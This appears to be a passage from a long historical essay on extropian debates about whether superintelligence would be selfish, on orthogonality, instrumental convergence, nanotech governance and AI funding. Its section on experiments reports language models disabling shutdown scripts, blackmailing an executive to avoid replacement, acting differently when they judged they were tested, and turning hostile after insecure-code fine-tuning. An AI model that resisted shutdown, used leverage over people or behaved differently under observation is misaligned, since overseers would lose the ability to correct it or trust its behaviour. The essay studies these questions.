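Den Otter thought that a mind with no self would probably do nothing, while a mind with a self would eventually reason its way to complete selfishness. He never spelled out the reasoning. He also wrote that a mind must be alive to act, whether its actions are altruistic or egoistic, which is a good reason not to infer egoism from the need to survive. A lifeboat crew, for example, has to keep the boat afloat to rescue anyone, but this gives the crew no reason to prefer the boat to the people in the water.

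He came closer to an argument on 24 March, when he wrote that altruism is a compromise among weak creatures that depend on each other and becomes redundant once a superintelligence can safely eliminate all competition. This may explain why altruism evolved, but people don't usually give up a value when they learn where it came from. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't care if a pocket calculator had grown on a tree and evolved its arithmetic, as long as it gave the right answers.

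Den Otter also thought that a mind unable to free itself from its original programming could hardly be called a Power. Yudkowsky asked why it would want to. He had now adopted the argument Bostrom had used against him a year earlier, that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Unless those goals gave it a reason, he thought, an AI was no more likely to become selfish than to reprogram itself "as a pepperoni pizza", though he still made one exception, for objective morality.

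Den Otter's prediction also conflicted with his belief that all ultimate goals are arbitrary. If they are, he had no grounds for expecting every rational mind to choose its own survival or pleasure. Yudkowsky pointed this out, but he made a similar unsupported assumption when he expected any objective morality to motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind.

### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that human goals contain a variable, "I", that each person fills in with their own name, because evolution had selected individuals ever since they were competing blobs of chemicals. An AI would have no such history. He imagined that if someone pointed at a young AI and told it to look at that, it would turn round and ask where. An older AI would understand what the person meant by its self, but still would not think its own welfare mattered.

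The AI might value parts of itself as tools. Yudkowsky compared them to his computer, which was useful to him but not an end in itself. He also denied that useful behaviour would become a new goal. Suppose an AI learns that retaliating sometimes serves its goals. Turning retaliation into an instinct could save perhaps a millisecond, but the AI would then also retaliate when doing so was harmful, so the change would serve its existing goals less well.

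The argument depends on an AI that knows its goals and edits itself deliberately. Evolution didn't work like that, which is why people can come to love money or revenge for its own sake. Developers of modern language models don't work like that either. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing down a goal system, and this process might reward self-protection without anyone having chosen it.

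An earlier version of this worry appeared in the March 2000 exchange. Den Otter said that AIs would have to evolve to become superintelligent, and Yudkowsky answered that evolution requires a population, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. AI companies have since created a population of AIs. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, argued that competition will favour AIs with selfish tendencies, because self-preservation, deception and the pursuit of power help a design to spread. But which traits spread depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders selected for animals that serve people, and AI companies also have reasons to prefer obedient products. The danger is greater where an AI can appear obedient to its developers without being so.

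*Creating Friendly AI* also improved on den Otter's first step. Yudkowsky called some subgoals "convergent" because they help with many different ultimate goals. The most general is to ensure that the future contains a capable mind with the same goals. Survival is a simple way to do this, but a mind with identical goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do as well. An AI that reasoned this way might let itself be deleted as soon as a copy was running. Den Otter would have considered that death, because he wanted his own consciousness to continue.

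Yudkowsky also gave exceptions. An AI with a task that can be finished once and for all has no use for survival afterwards, and an AI whose goal is to end itself needs to survive only long enough to do so. But he also listed a convergent subgoal that frightened him, which was to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers or machinery. An AI would do this even for a tiny extra benefit if nothing in its goals gave weight to leaving people as they are. His example was an AI whose only ultimate goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Such an AI could kill everyone without being selfish, hostile or afraid of people.

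### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought that an objective morality might exist and that a superintelligence might find it. He began designing a friendly AI as a contingency plan in case it didn't. According to the summary of his September 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this plan gave him a line of retreat that let him slowly reconsider his views on morality.

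He dated the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he wrote that he had avoided updating his plans for six years, and then had to admit "I don't know how to do this yet." He had understood that someone could prove an action was the best available, take it, and still die as a result. In December 2002 he also wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would spend at least $100 million a year on it. That was closer to what den Otter and Brown had wanted, though he thought too few people cared about it for anyone to provide the money.

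By 2004 Yudkowsky was avoiding the idea of a mind that discovers what is right. In an update to his theory of friendliness, he wrote that it would be more accurate to call what he wanted to build a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" than an artificial intelligence (Yudkowsky, 2004). An optimisation process steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, which doesn't imply that the outcomes it steers towards are good.

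Yudkowsky explained the original mistake in two other essays from September 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he traced it to his upbringing. His parents told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When someone objected that an intelligent mind need not be good, he took this for denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He recalled thinking, "Surely, then, superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that some moral ideas require intelligence, but not that every intelligent mind will care about them.

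The other essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, dealt with his argument that the possibility of a meaningless life cancels out of any decision. He now thought he had treated value as a kind of stuff that the world either contains or lacks. He noted that if every outcome were worth 100 instead of 0, the choice between them would matter just as little. He had also thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that discovers it, and had assumed that whatever could compel every mind must be what people mean by "right". Even if a superintelligence found a goal that all minds must follow, people might therefore not recognise it as good.

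The essay is slightly unfair to the younger Yudkowsky, who had admitted to Bostrom in 1998 that morality might not bind superintelligences. He went ahead anyway because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would come first. He later rejected that excuse, writing that being in a hurry doesn't make a vague idea safe to build on. He also wrote that he had been good at finding flaws in other people's positions but had not looked as hard for them in his own.

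Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* discusses a story by Yudkowsky in which humans meet intelligent aliens who eat their own children. The aliens have thought about the practice and had the power to change it, and they still consider it right. A story can't prove that such minds are possible, but this one shows how much Yudkowsky's views had changed since 1998, when he would have expected any advanced species to correct such a serious mistake.

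### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In 2008 Omohundro generalized the argument from survival. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Such an AI will try to improve itself, act rationally, preserve its goals, keep its measure of success from being corrupted, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His best-known example is a robot built only to win at chess. It can't play chess once unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

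The robot resists because its goal never ends. If its goal were to win one game and then switch off, it would have a reason to resist only until the game ended. Omohundro's drives therefore apply best to AIs that consistently pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and designers can choose to build more limited ones. Their choice is partly commercial, because an AI that can pursue a goal for months is worth more to a business than one that stops after each task.

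Four years later Bostrom separated the two claims that Yudkowsky and den Otter had been arguing about:

- **The orthogonality thesis:** Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
- **The instrumental convergence thesis:** Some means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

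He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His list of convergent means included surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone leads to neither altruism nor selfishness. The usual philosophical objection is based on moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly judges an act to be right is moved to do it. Yudkowsky's early confidence in superintelligence depended on something like this view, which he later rejected. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps in the case for AI danger Caplan denied, and his statement of orthogonality included the claim that "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he wasn't sure what the more technical parts meant.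 An internalist can also accept a weaker form of the thesis, because a machine might predict exactly what people call right without sincerely judging it to be right, and so without being moved to act on it.

A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible. The same training produces a model's abilities and its goals, so some combinations may be far more likely than others. This objection is correct, and we can't infer the probability of disaster from the thesis alone. But the thesis does remove the young Yudkowsky's reason for leaving the goals to the machine.

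The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open, but would have no general tendency to seek survival or resources. Such an agent may want nothing that requires it to exist. Companies, however, want AIs that can complete long projects, and survival and resources usually do help with those goals. Instrumental convergence is therefore more convincing as a claim about the AIs that people are likely to build than about all possible minds.

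### Experiments on language models

Researchers have since tested parts of this dispute on real systems, though not on superintelligent ones. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down once they asked for another problem. Over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish. One model did this in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown.

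This looks like Omohundro's chess robot, since the models kept themselves running to complete a task. But training may simply have taught them to get past obstacles, whether or not those obstacles threaten them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated an early version of the experiment and found that the models they tested stopped resisting when the prompt clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. That is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive. However, the Palisade team found that models were more likely to resist if told they would never run again, even though this had no bearing on the mathematics task.

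In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, put sixteen models to work at a fictional company, with access to its email. In one scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it, that the company's aims now conflicted with the goal it had been given, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models also attempted blackmail when they faced only the replacement or only the conflict of goals. When the researchers removed both, the models did their work without attempting blackmail.

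These results count against Yudkowsky's claim that an AI is as likely to favour "some quark somewhere" as itself, but they don't show that den Otter was right about the reason. Language models learn from text written by people, which is full of characters who fight for their lives, so they may be imitating an evolved trait that den Otter and Yudkowsky both knew well. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail, so the percentages don't measure how often a model would resort to it in ordinary use.

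Researchers also can't be sure that models behave the same way outside a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Brown predicted in 1998 that AIs would fool anyone who tested their morals. The gap fits his prediction but doesn't prove an intention to deceive, because a model might also respond differently if it treats the scenario as fiction.

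*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, bears more directly on whether intelligence brings good goals. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to those questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, which showed that the flawed code alone had not caused it.

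After the training, the model could still hold a fluent conversation, but its apparent values were much worse, as the orthogonality thesis allows. The experiment also showed that a model's values can be closely connected, since narrow training on code changed its answers about people. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, which gives some hope for Bostrom's plan to teach a machine a general concern for what people mean by "good". Yudkowsky had once hoped that errors in a mind's values would cancel out as it improved. In this experiment a small error spread instead, but GPT-4o was not rewriting itself, so the result can't show what would happen to a seed AI.

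## Whether survival required money and powerful allies

If a superintelligence's goals depend on how people build and train it, survival depends partly on who builds it, who pays them and who can stop them. Den Otter wanted transhumanists to get rich and run their own laboratory. Yudkowsky hoped that volunteers and charitable donors would back an AI project open to everyone. Eric Drexler and Nick Bostrom thought governments would need to contain the most dangerous technologies, an unwelcome idea on a largely libertarian mailing list.

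### A club with its own laboratory

Den Otter argued in September 1998 that only a handful of people grasped what was coming, and that most of them were almost certainly transhumanists. He thought this awareness, along with the movement's many scientists and engineers, gave transhumanists a huge advantage. He said they should keep watch on AI, nanotechnology and brain implants, acquire wealth "by any effective means", and set up a research facility where they could turn themselves into superintelligences.

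Yudkowsky answered, "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power." He thought that if anyone had an advantage, it was Zyvex or the laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that extropians all working together would only slow things down. Den Otter agreed about the money, calling the lack of it a major flaw that deserved more attention than any other, and wrote "Money=power, money=life." But he wouldn't trust Zyvex or MIT with his life. When Yudkowsky asked whether he was sure he was one of the chosen, den Otter replied that he had chosen himself and that anyone else could do the same.

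By March 1999 den Otter was saying that accumulating wealth was arguably the most useful thing any transhumanist organisation could do. Mike Lorrey had predicted that uploading would spread as other technologies do, first to test subjects, then to people who could pay, and then to everyone else as the price fell. Den Otter thought the price would not have time to fall, because the Singularity would follow almost immediately after the first expensive prototypes appeared in one or a few laboratories. He expected anyone who couldn't afford those first machines to miss their chance.

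If progress is that fast, den Otter was right that early access matters. But members could buy a place only if the machine's owner was willing to sell one, and by den Otter's own reasoning the owner should refuse, since every additional Power is a threat. The club therefore needed its own laboratory, which would cost far more than a place on someone else's machine. Yudkowsky expected the first upload of a single person to take something like the Manhattan Project, which cost about $20 billion in 1990s money. If 6,000 members had each put in $100,000, the club would have had $600 million, or 3 per cent of that amount.

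Nothing suggests that the club ever raised money. On the day of Yudkowsky's reply, a member, Mitchell Porter, set up a mailing list about the nature of superintelligence. Den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, recommended adding a second list, "transtopia", for practical ways to survive.

### Why Yudkowsky expected nobody to join

In July 1999 Yudkowsky argued that anyone who insists on uploading first can cooperate only with a small group, and can't rely on open-source projects or charitable foundations. Den Otter disagreed. He wrote that he could work with people who advanced his cause without knowing it, and that his plan wasn't secret anyway, because it was all over the web. These answers conflict, since helpers who can read the plan will soon learn of it.

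Yudkowsky parodied the invitation to volunteers as a request to help develop nanotechnology, after which the organizers would conquer the world, reduce the volunteers to serfdom, and crush them like bugs. He thought evolution had made people very good at noticing when someone is taking advantage of them. Den Otter replied that everyone who joined would get an equal chance to upload, and that people who stayed away because they feared a trick would "die like the lemmings they are". Yudkowsky compared this offer to promising every Linux programmer a computer factory.

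A recruit also had no way to enforce the promise. Den Otter had said that all bets were off once the members had uploaded, and when Lorrey asked whom he trusted, he said no one. Someone who wanted to survive might reasonably prefer an organisation that promised less but would suffer more for breaking its word.

Yudkowsky could find allies more easily because he didn't care who succeeded. He could cheer den Otter on, since he would count it as a success if den Otter managed to upload himself. He objected only that den Otter was willing to slow other people down. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology was going to blow up the world, yet he would not "lift the smallest finger against it". He compared sabotage to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He pointed out that the same people often worked on several technologies, and that an attack on him would do more harm to intelligence amplification,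 on which he had written a guide, than to AI.

Paul Hughes asked why, if open source was good for AI, people shouldn't develop nanotechnology the same way instead of leaving it to secretive governments and corporations. His question exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's plan, because publishing a design attracts contributors but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it. Yudkowsky could ignore this risk for AI only while he thought that its builders had little influence over what a superintelligence would do. After the Singularity Institute was founded, he added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that the Institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method. The Institute still relied on donations.

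### Screening the first uploads

Lorrey thought that "integrity and trust", not technology, would be the main obstacle to a Singularity. He had already suggested lie detectors and an oath of office for the first uploads, and later the same day he added two safeguards. Candidates would take tests of whether they would keep a promise even if nobody could punish them for breaking it. They would also accept built-in restrictions, like the laws governing robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded and could keep each other in check.

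Den Otter had already asked why the rich and powerful would consent to screening, and how anyone could be sure they had found every candidate. He also thought candidates could bribe the investigators. These are strong objections, because whoever owns the first machine decides who gets into it. Someone would need power over the laboratory to make the owner accept Lorrey's tests, and Lorrey didn't say who.

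Yudkowsky expected a "HUGE ORGANIZATION" to carry out the first upload, and to choose somebody like Lee Daniel Crocker for it, a list member who respected other people's goals. He wrote that if den Otter somehow became rich enough to do it alone, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". He concluded that altruism is the best strategy even for a selfish person. Crocker replied, in a message that Lorrey quoted, that he wouldn't trust himself, because he was an altruist only while he needed other people's cooperation, and that he was more committed to rationality than to humanity.

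Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would keep an oath. He thought people had evolved a sense of honour because they make mistakes, have different goals and can hurt each other. He said he had a rule against ever using humanity for spare atoms, but he expected it to disappear if he became superintelligent, because his reason for it was that a mortal mind might misjudge the situation. Lorrey's built-in restrictions would not have to last for ever, but they would have to hold while the first uploads were improving themselves, when the designers would understand the uploads least.

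### Drexler's coalition and the Foresight guidelines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had considered how to get power over the laboratories. He argued that citizens of a democracy can stop dangerous research at home but not in other countries, so a local ban merely gives someone else the lead. He wanted cooperating democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences. Researchers could experiment in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them.

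The plan requires the democracies to keep cooperating even when each could gain from winning alone. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, includes a scenario in which they stop cooperating. Japan leads in nanotechnology, a hostile Europe is second, and the United States trails but is starting to catch up. Military strategists play war games and are shaken by the results.

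The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to start, tried self-regulation first. Drexler, Ralph Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and drafted guidelines for developers of nanotechnology. The version of June 2000 included these rules:

- No artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers could, for example, make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature.
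- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the device can't evolve.
- Developers should share the means of making such devices only with responsible people who have agreed to the guidelines, though anyone may use safe products.

The participants preferred to deny technology and markets to anyone who broke the guidelines, and to offer cheaper insurance to those who followed them. They didn't endorse a treaty, arguing that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave 0.01 per cent to develop the technology, and would put countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

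Their model was the set of genetic engineering rules that the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) had introduced in the 1970s, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But NIH could withhold grants from institutions that broke its rules, whereas the Foresight Institute had no comparable power. Denying technology to outsiders also works only while the people who follow the rules have the best technology.

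In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) gave governments a larger role. He thought treaties might cover particular weapons made with nanotechnology, though not the underlying manufacturing methods, and he called for controls by governments as well as by researchers and industry. But he worried that strict rules would mainly handicap the countries that followed them, and he doubted that limits in democracies would slow development elsewhere, citing China's active research programme.

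### Joy's call to give the technologies up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a more drastic solution in *Wired* magazine in the spring of 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one important way, because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. He knew this would be difficult because companies were developing the technologies for profit, and he expected it to require intrusive inspections and scientists willing to report their colleagues. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

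Extropians reacted differently to Joy's essay. One list member predicted that many others would disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity could and should be prevented. Ken Clements expected the essay to be a watershed. Joy took part in a Foresight workshop that May and suggested the insurance requirement, so he was willing to work on milder measures too.

Max More replied for the extropians in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits, and noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that if only some countries complied, they would disarm themselves and leave power with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop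 the technologies faster instead, and to work on defences.

The history of biological weapons gives each man some support. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, as More's argument would predict. But the United States was not harmed by giving up its own programme, because it could still deter an attack by other means. A country can safely give up developing a technology as a weapon if it has another way to defend against or deter attacks that use it.

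More's second objection was that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it wouldn't necessarily be the most ethical choice. Den Otter, by contrast, had called survival the prime directive. The objection also makes More's position harder to test, because no estimate of the danger would settle the question for someone who values the pursuit of knowledge enough to accept that danger.

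Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with More that the technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. More accepted such voluntary limits where a safer method was available, but expected reckless developers to ignore them. A chapter in *The Invisible Future*, written from outside transhumanism, criticised the debate for leaving out broader social responses and warned that so much gloom might discourage people from acting.

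More's plan relied on powerful allies too, although he presented it as an alternative to political control. For open societies to stay ahead of their enemies and defend everyone else, somebody has to pay for the defences and decide when to use them. When the weapons are as dangerous as the ones he and Joy had in mind, that would almost certainly be a government.

### Bostrom's case for force

Bostrom was more willing than More to say what governments might have to do. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grew out of his talk at a Foresight gathering in April 2001. When he posted an earlier draft on the institute's website, he wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

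Bostrom described a case in which a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler. Destructive replicators are much easier to make than defences against them, designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom argued that sooner or later somebody would release one and destroy the biosphere. He concluded that governments would have to limit the use of assemblers, and monitor everyone who had them, until defences were ready. If a country refused to join even under pressure, the others should be prepared to use force against it before it had attacked anyone. He thought a country that went ahead without regulation would endanger the world more than one that fired several nuclear missiles in random directions.

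Bostrom wanted people to discuss preemptive intervention in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has been demonstrated, and here the demonstration might kill everyone. He also wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary, and suggested compensating the people of the country attacked.

His conclusion follows if the facts are as he describes them, but a real government would have to act on uncertain intelligence. A year after the paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. The same argument would also give two rival alliances a reason to strike first if each regarded the other as irresponsible. A war between nuclear powers could do enormous damage even if neither had a dangerous assembler.

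Bostrom's more general policy was "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. He thought governments could seldom stop a profitable technology completely, but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted them to try to get vaccines developed before biological weapons, for example, and defences against replicators before replicators themselves.

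Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He wrote that its dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that if it came early it could shorten the time between the first nanoweapons and adequate defences. This was close to Yudkowsky's old reason for wanting to beat the nanotechnologists. Bostrom's main exception would have pleased den Otter. If it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, Bostrom thought nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

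But a danger that people must face eventually may still be smaller if they have longer to prepare. Bostrom himself made this case for waiting in 1998. In 2002 he weighed that benefit against the threat of nanoweapons, which he thought might arrive first. Nobody has built such weapons, so his original advice now looks better.

The paper also gives a reason people might need a "singleton", a single power at the top, even if nobody attacks anyone. Bostrom imagined a future in which some minds spend part of their resources on "hobbies", activities that people value but that don't make the minds more productive. Minds without hobbies would gradually outcompete them. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a society without the tax would grow faster and replace it. Bostrom thought only a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence,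 might be able to keep the tax in place everywhere. He left open whether one would form.

### The patrons arrive

The Extropy Institute never secured enough funding. In a 2023 comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, Max More recalled that two graduate students with no money had founded the institute, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

In the same comment, More credited Hal Finney and other extropians with creating Bitcoin. Nobody has established who invented it, but Finney received the first transaction, in January 2009. Bitcoin made some of its early users rich, which advanced den Otter's wealth strategy more than anything he proposed himself. Finney, however, had developed ALS, a nerve disease that no amount of money could cure. He sold some of his bitcoin to pay for care, and Alcor froze him after he died in 2014.

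Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the most important early patron. According to BioEdge, he gave $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey had helped to found. Fortune (2016) reported that the foundation said it had given away more than $4 million for research, with funding from Thiel. He was also one of the largest early donors to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

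In December 2010 Thiel's foundation brought several of these groups together for an evening with wealthy donors. Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* quotes the programme, which listed an hour of networking and then five-minute talks by speakers from the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute, Humanity+, de Grey's new SENS Foundation and other groups. The entrepreneur Jason Hope gave SENS the $500,000.

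Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, supported much of the rest of the field. Fortune (2020) reported that he had co-founded two existential risk organisations and donated to Yudkowsky's institute and to Bostrom's at Oxford. Bostrom's views influenced Elon Musk, who also donated to the Oxford institute.

Den Otter was therefore right that the movement could do little without money, but Yudkowsky was right about how to raise it. Rich people gave to organisations that promised to benefit everyone, without having to be sold a place in a club. Some of them also hoped to benefit personally.

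### Laboratories as allies

Some patrons also invested in the companies building AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's venture fund became one of the company's first large investors. Tallinn and Musk invested too. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to the founders' demands for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology.

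Musk did not trust Google with such a powerful technology. Sam Altman told him in an email that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In 2015 the two men helped to start OpenAI as a non-profit, and Thiel was among the backers who together pledged $1 billion. *Fortune* described it as "a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind". In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment.

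Supporters of these alliances can point to real influence. People who took extinction seriously got jobs at the leading laboratories, where they could study the dangers using the most advanced models. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Den Otter would have recognised the reasoning that people who can't trust an outside laboratory with their lives should own part of it or work there.

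That influence has been weakest when it conflicted with money. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Altman was back within five days. The board was a much weaker safeguard than OpenAI's founders had intended. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons.

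The alliances arguably made things worse by adding competitors. People worried about Google started OpenAI, and people worried about OpenAI started Anthropic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a rival and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the events he listed did happen.

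Other people would have built powerful AI anyway, though perhaps later. In 2012, researchers in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition that attracted large investments, and in 2017 a team at Google published the design behind modern language models. Neither group depended on money from the extropians' circle. The patrons probably made the race start earlier and helped decide who was in it, rather than causing it.

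Whether it was worthwhile for patrons to back a careful AI company depends on whether helping that company lead reduced the risk more than the added competition increased it. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company leads and a 20 per cent chance if a careless one does. If patrons raise the chance that a careful company leads from a quarter to a half, the overall risk falls from 17.5 to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition makes every company less careful about safety and adds three percentage points, the risk rises to 18 per cent, slightly higher than it was without the patrons. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

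### Agreements with governments

Governments became involved much later than Drexler had wanted. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, several companies agreed to let governments test new models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving an American government institute access to their major models before release.

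These agreements resembled the Foresight guidelines more than Bostrom's plan, because companies joined them voluntarily and no one threatened to use force. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had refused to act against a technology that he expected to destroy the world, had come to support the use of force. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful models and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

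By 2026 the American government was using its power more directly. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that its commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

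For five of those six companies, Thiel, Tallinn or Musk had helped to fund either the company or a laboratory it later bought, though Thiel's 2004 investment in Facebook, now Meta, had nothing to do with AI. The patrons' money therefore connected people from a small movement to the companies that now negotiate with the White House, but it didn't give the movement control over what those companies agree to. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but that won't help much if the rules are too weak, and the accord doesn't bind companies in China.

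Drexler now works on the problem of rivals who don't trust each other. His *About the Author* page mentions research on cooperative security and on "structured transparency", which means letting others check particular facts without revealing everything else. Such checks may be easier for AI than for nanotechnology, because the most advanced models need scarce chips and enormous data centres, so inspectors would at least know where to look. Inspections would be less useful once a company had published a finished model, because anyone with enough computers could run a copy.

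## Whether delay costs lives, and how the longevity movement answered

An agreement to slow AI down may make AI safer, but it also postpones any cures a superintelligence would find. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), a non-profit called the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end all deaths, about 620 million people would die because of the delay. Extropians had been arguing since the 1990s about what people would lose by waiting, and the question was personal for them because many of them hoped never to die.

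### Mortality as a reason to hurry

In September 1998 den Otter connected longevity with the singularity, telling Yudkowsky that mortality was the only rational reason to hurry, because people who no longer aged could take their time. In July 1999 the two of them and Billy Brown argued in a thread called "longevity vs singularity", which soon turned into a dispute about how hard uploading would be.

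He was right that ageing greatly affects how dangerous it is to wait. In the 1999 thread, den Otter thought he would have to hold AI back for 20 years. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has a roughly 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, and so about a 39 per cent chance of dying during the wait. Waiting improves that person's overall odds only if it raises the chance of surviving the AI by about two-thirds, for example from 50 to 83 per cent. Someone who stayed as healthy as a 20-year-old would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of dying in those 20 years, and should wait even if that raised the chance of surviving the AI only from 50 to 51 per cent.

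Yudkowsky wanted to move fast mainly because he expected a war to destroy the world, but he also cited the death toll. In *Staring into the Singularity* he wrote that he'd had enough of a planet where 150,000 people died every day.

Den Otter had no cure for ageing, so he had to decide what to do while he was still mortal. He thought he would most probably fail and die, but that he might as well try because there was "nothing to lose". He gave the same reason for signing up for cryonics. But he would not have entered his own imaginary machine, which kills its user nine times in ten. Someone with nothing to lose should get in, but den Otter preferred to look for better odds. Whether that was sensible depends on how long he could expect to live and how fast the odds would improve. Bostrom later built a model from these two quantities, after becoming known for an argument that puts safety far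 ahead of speed.

### Maxipok

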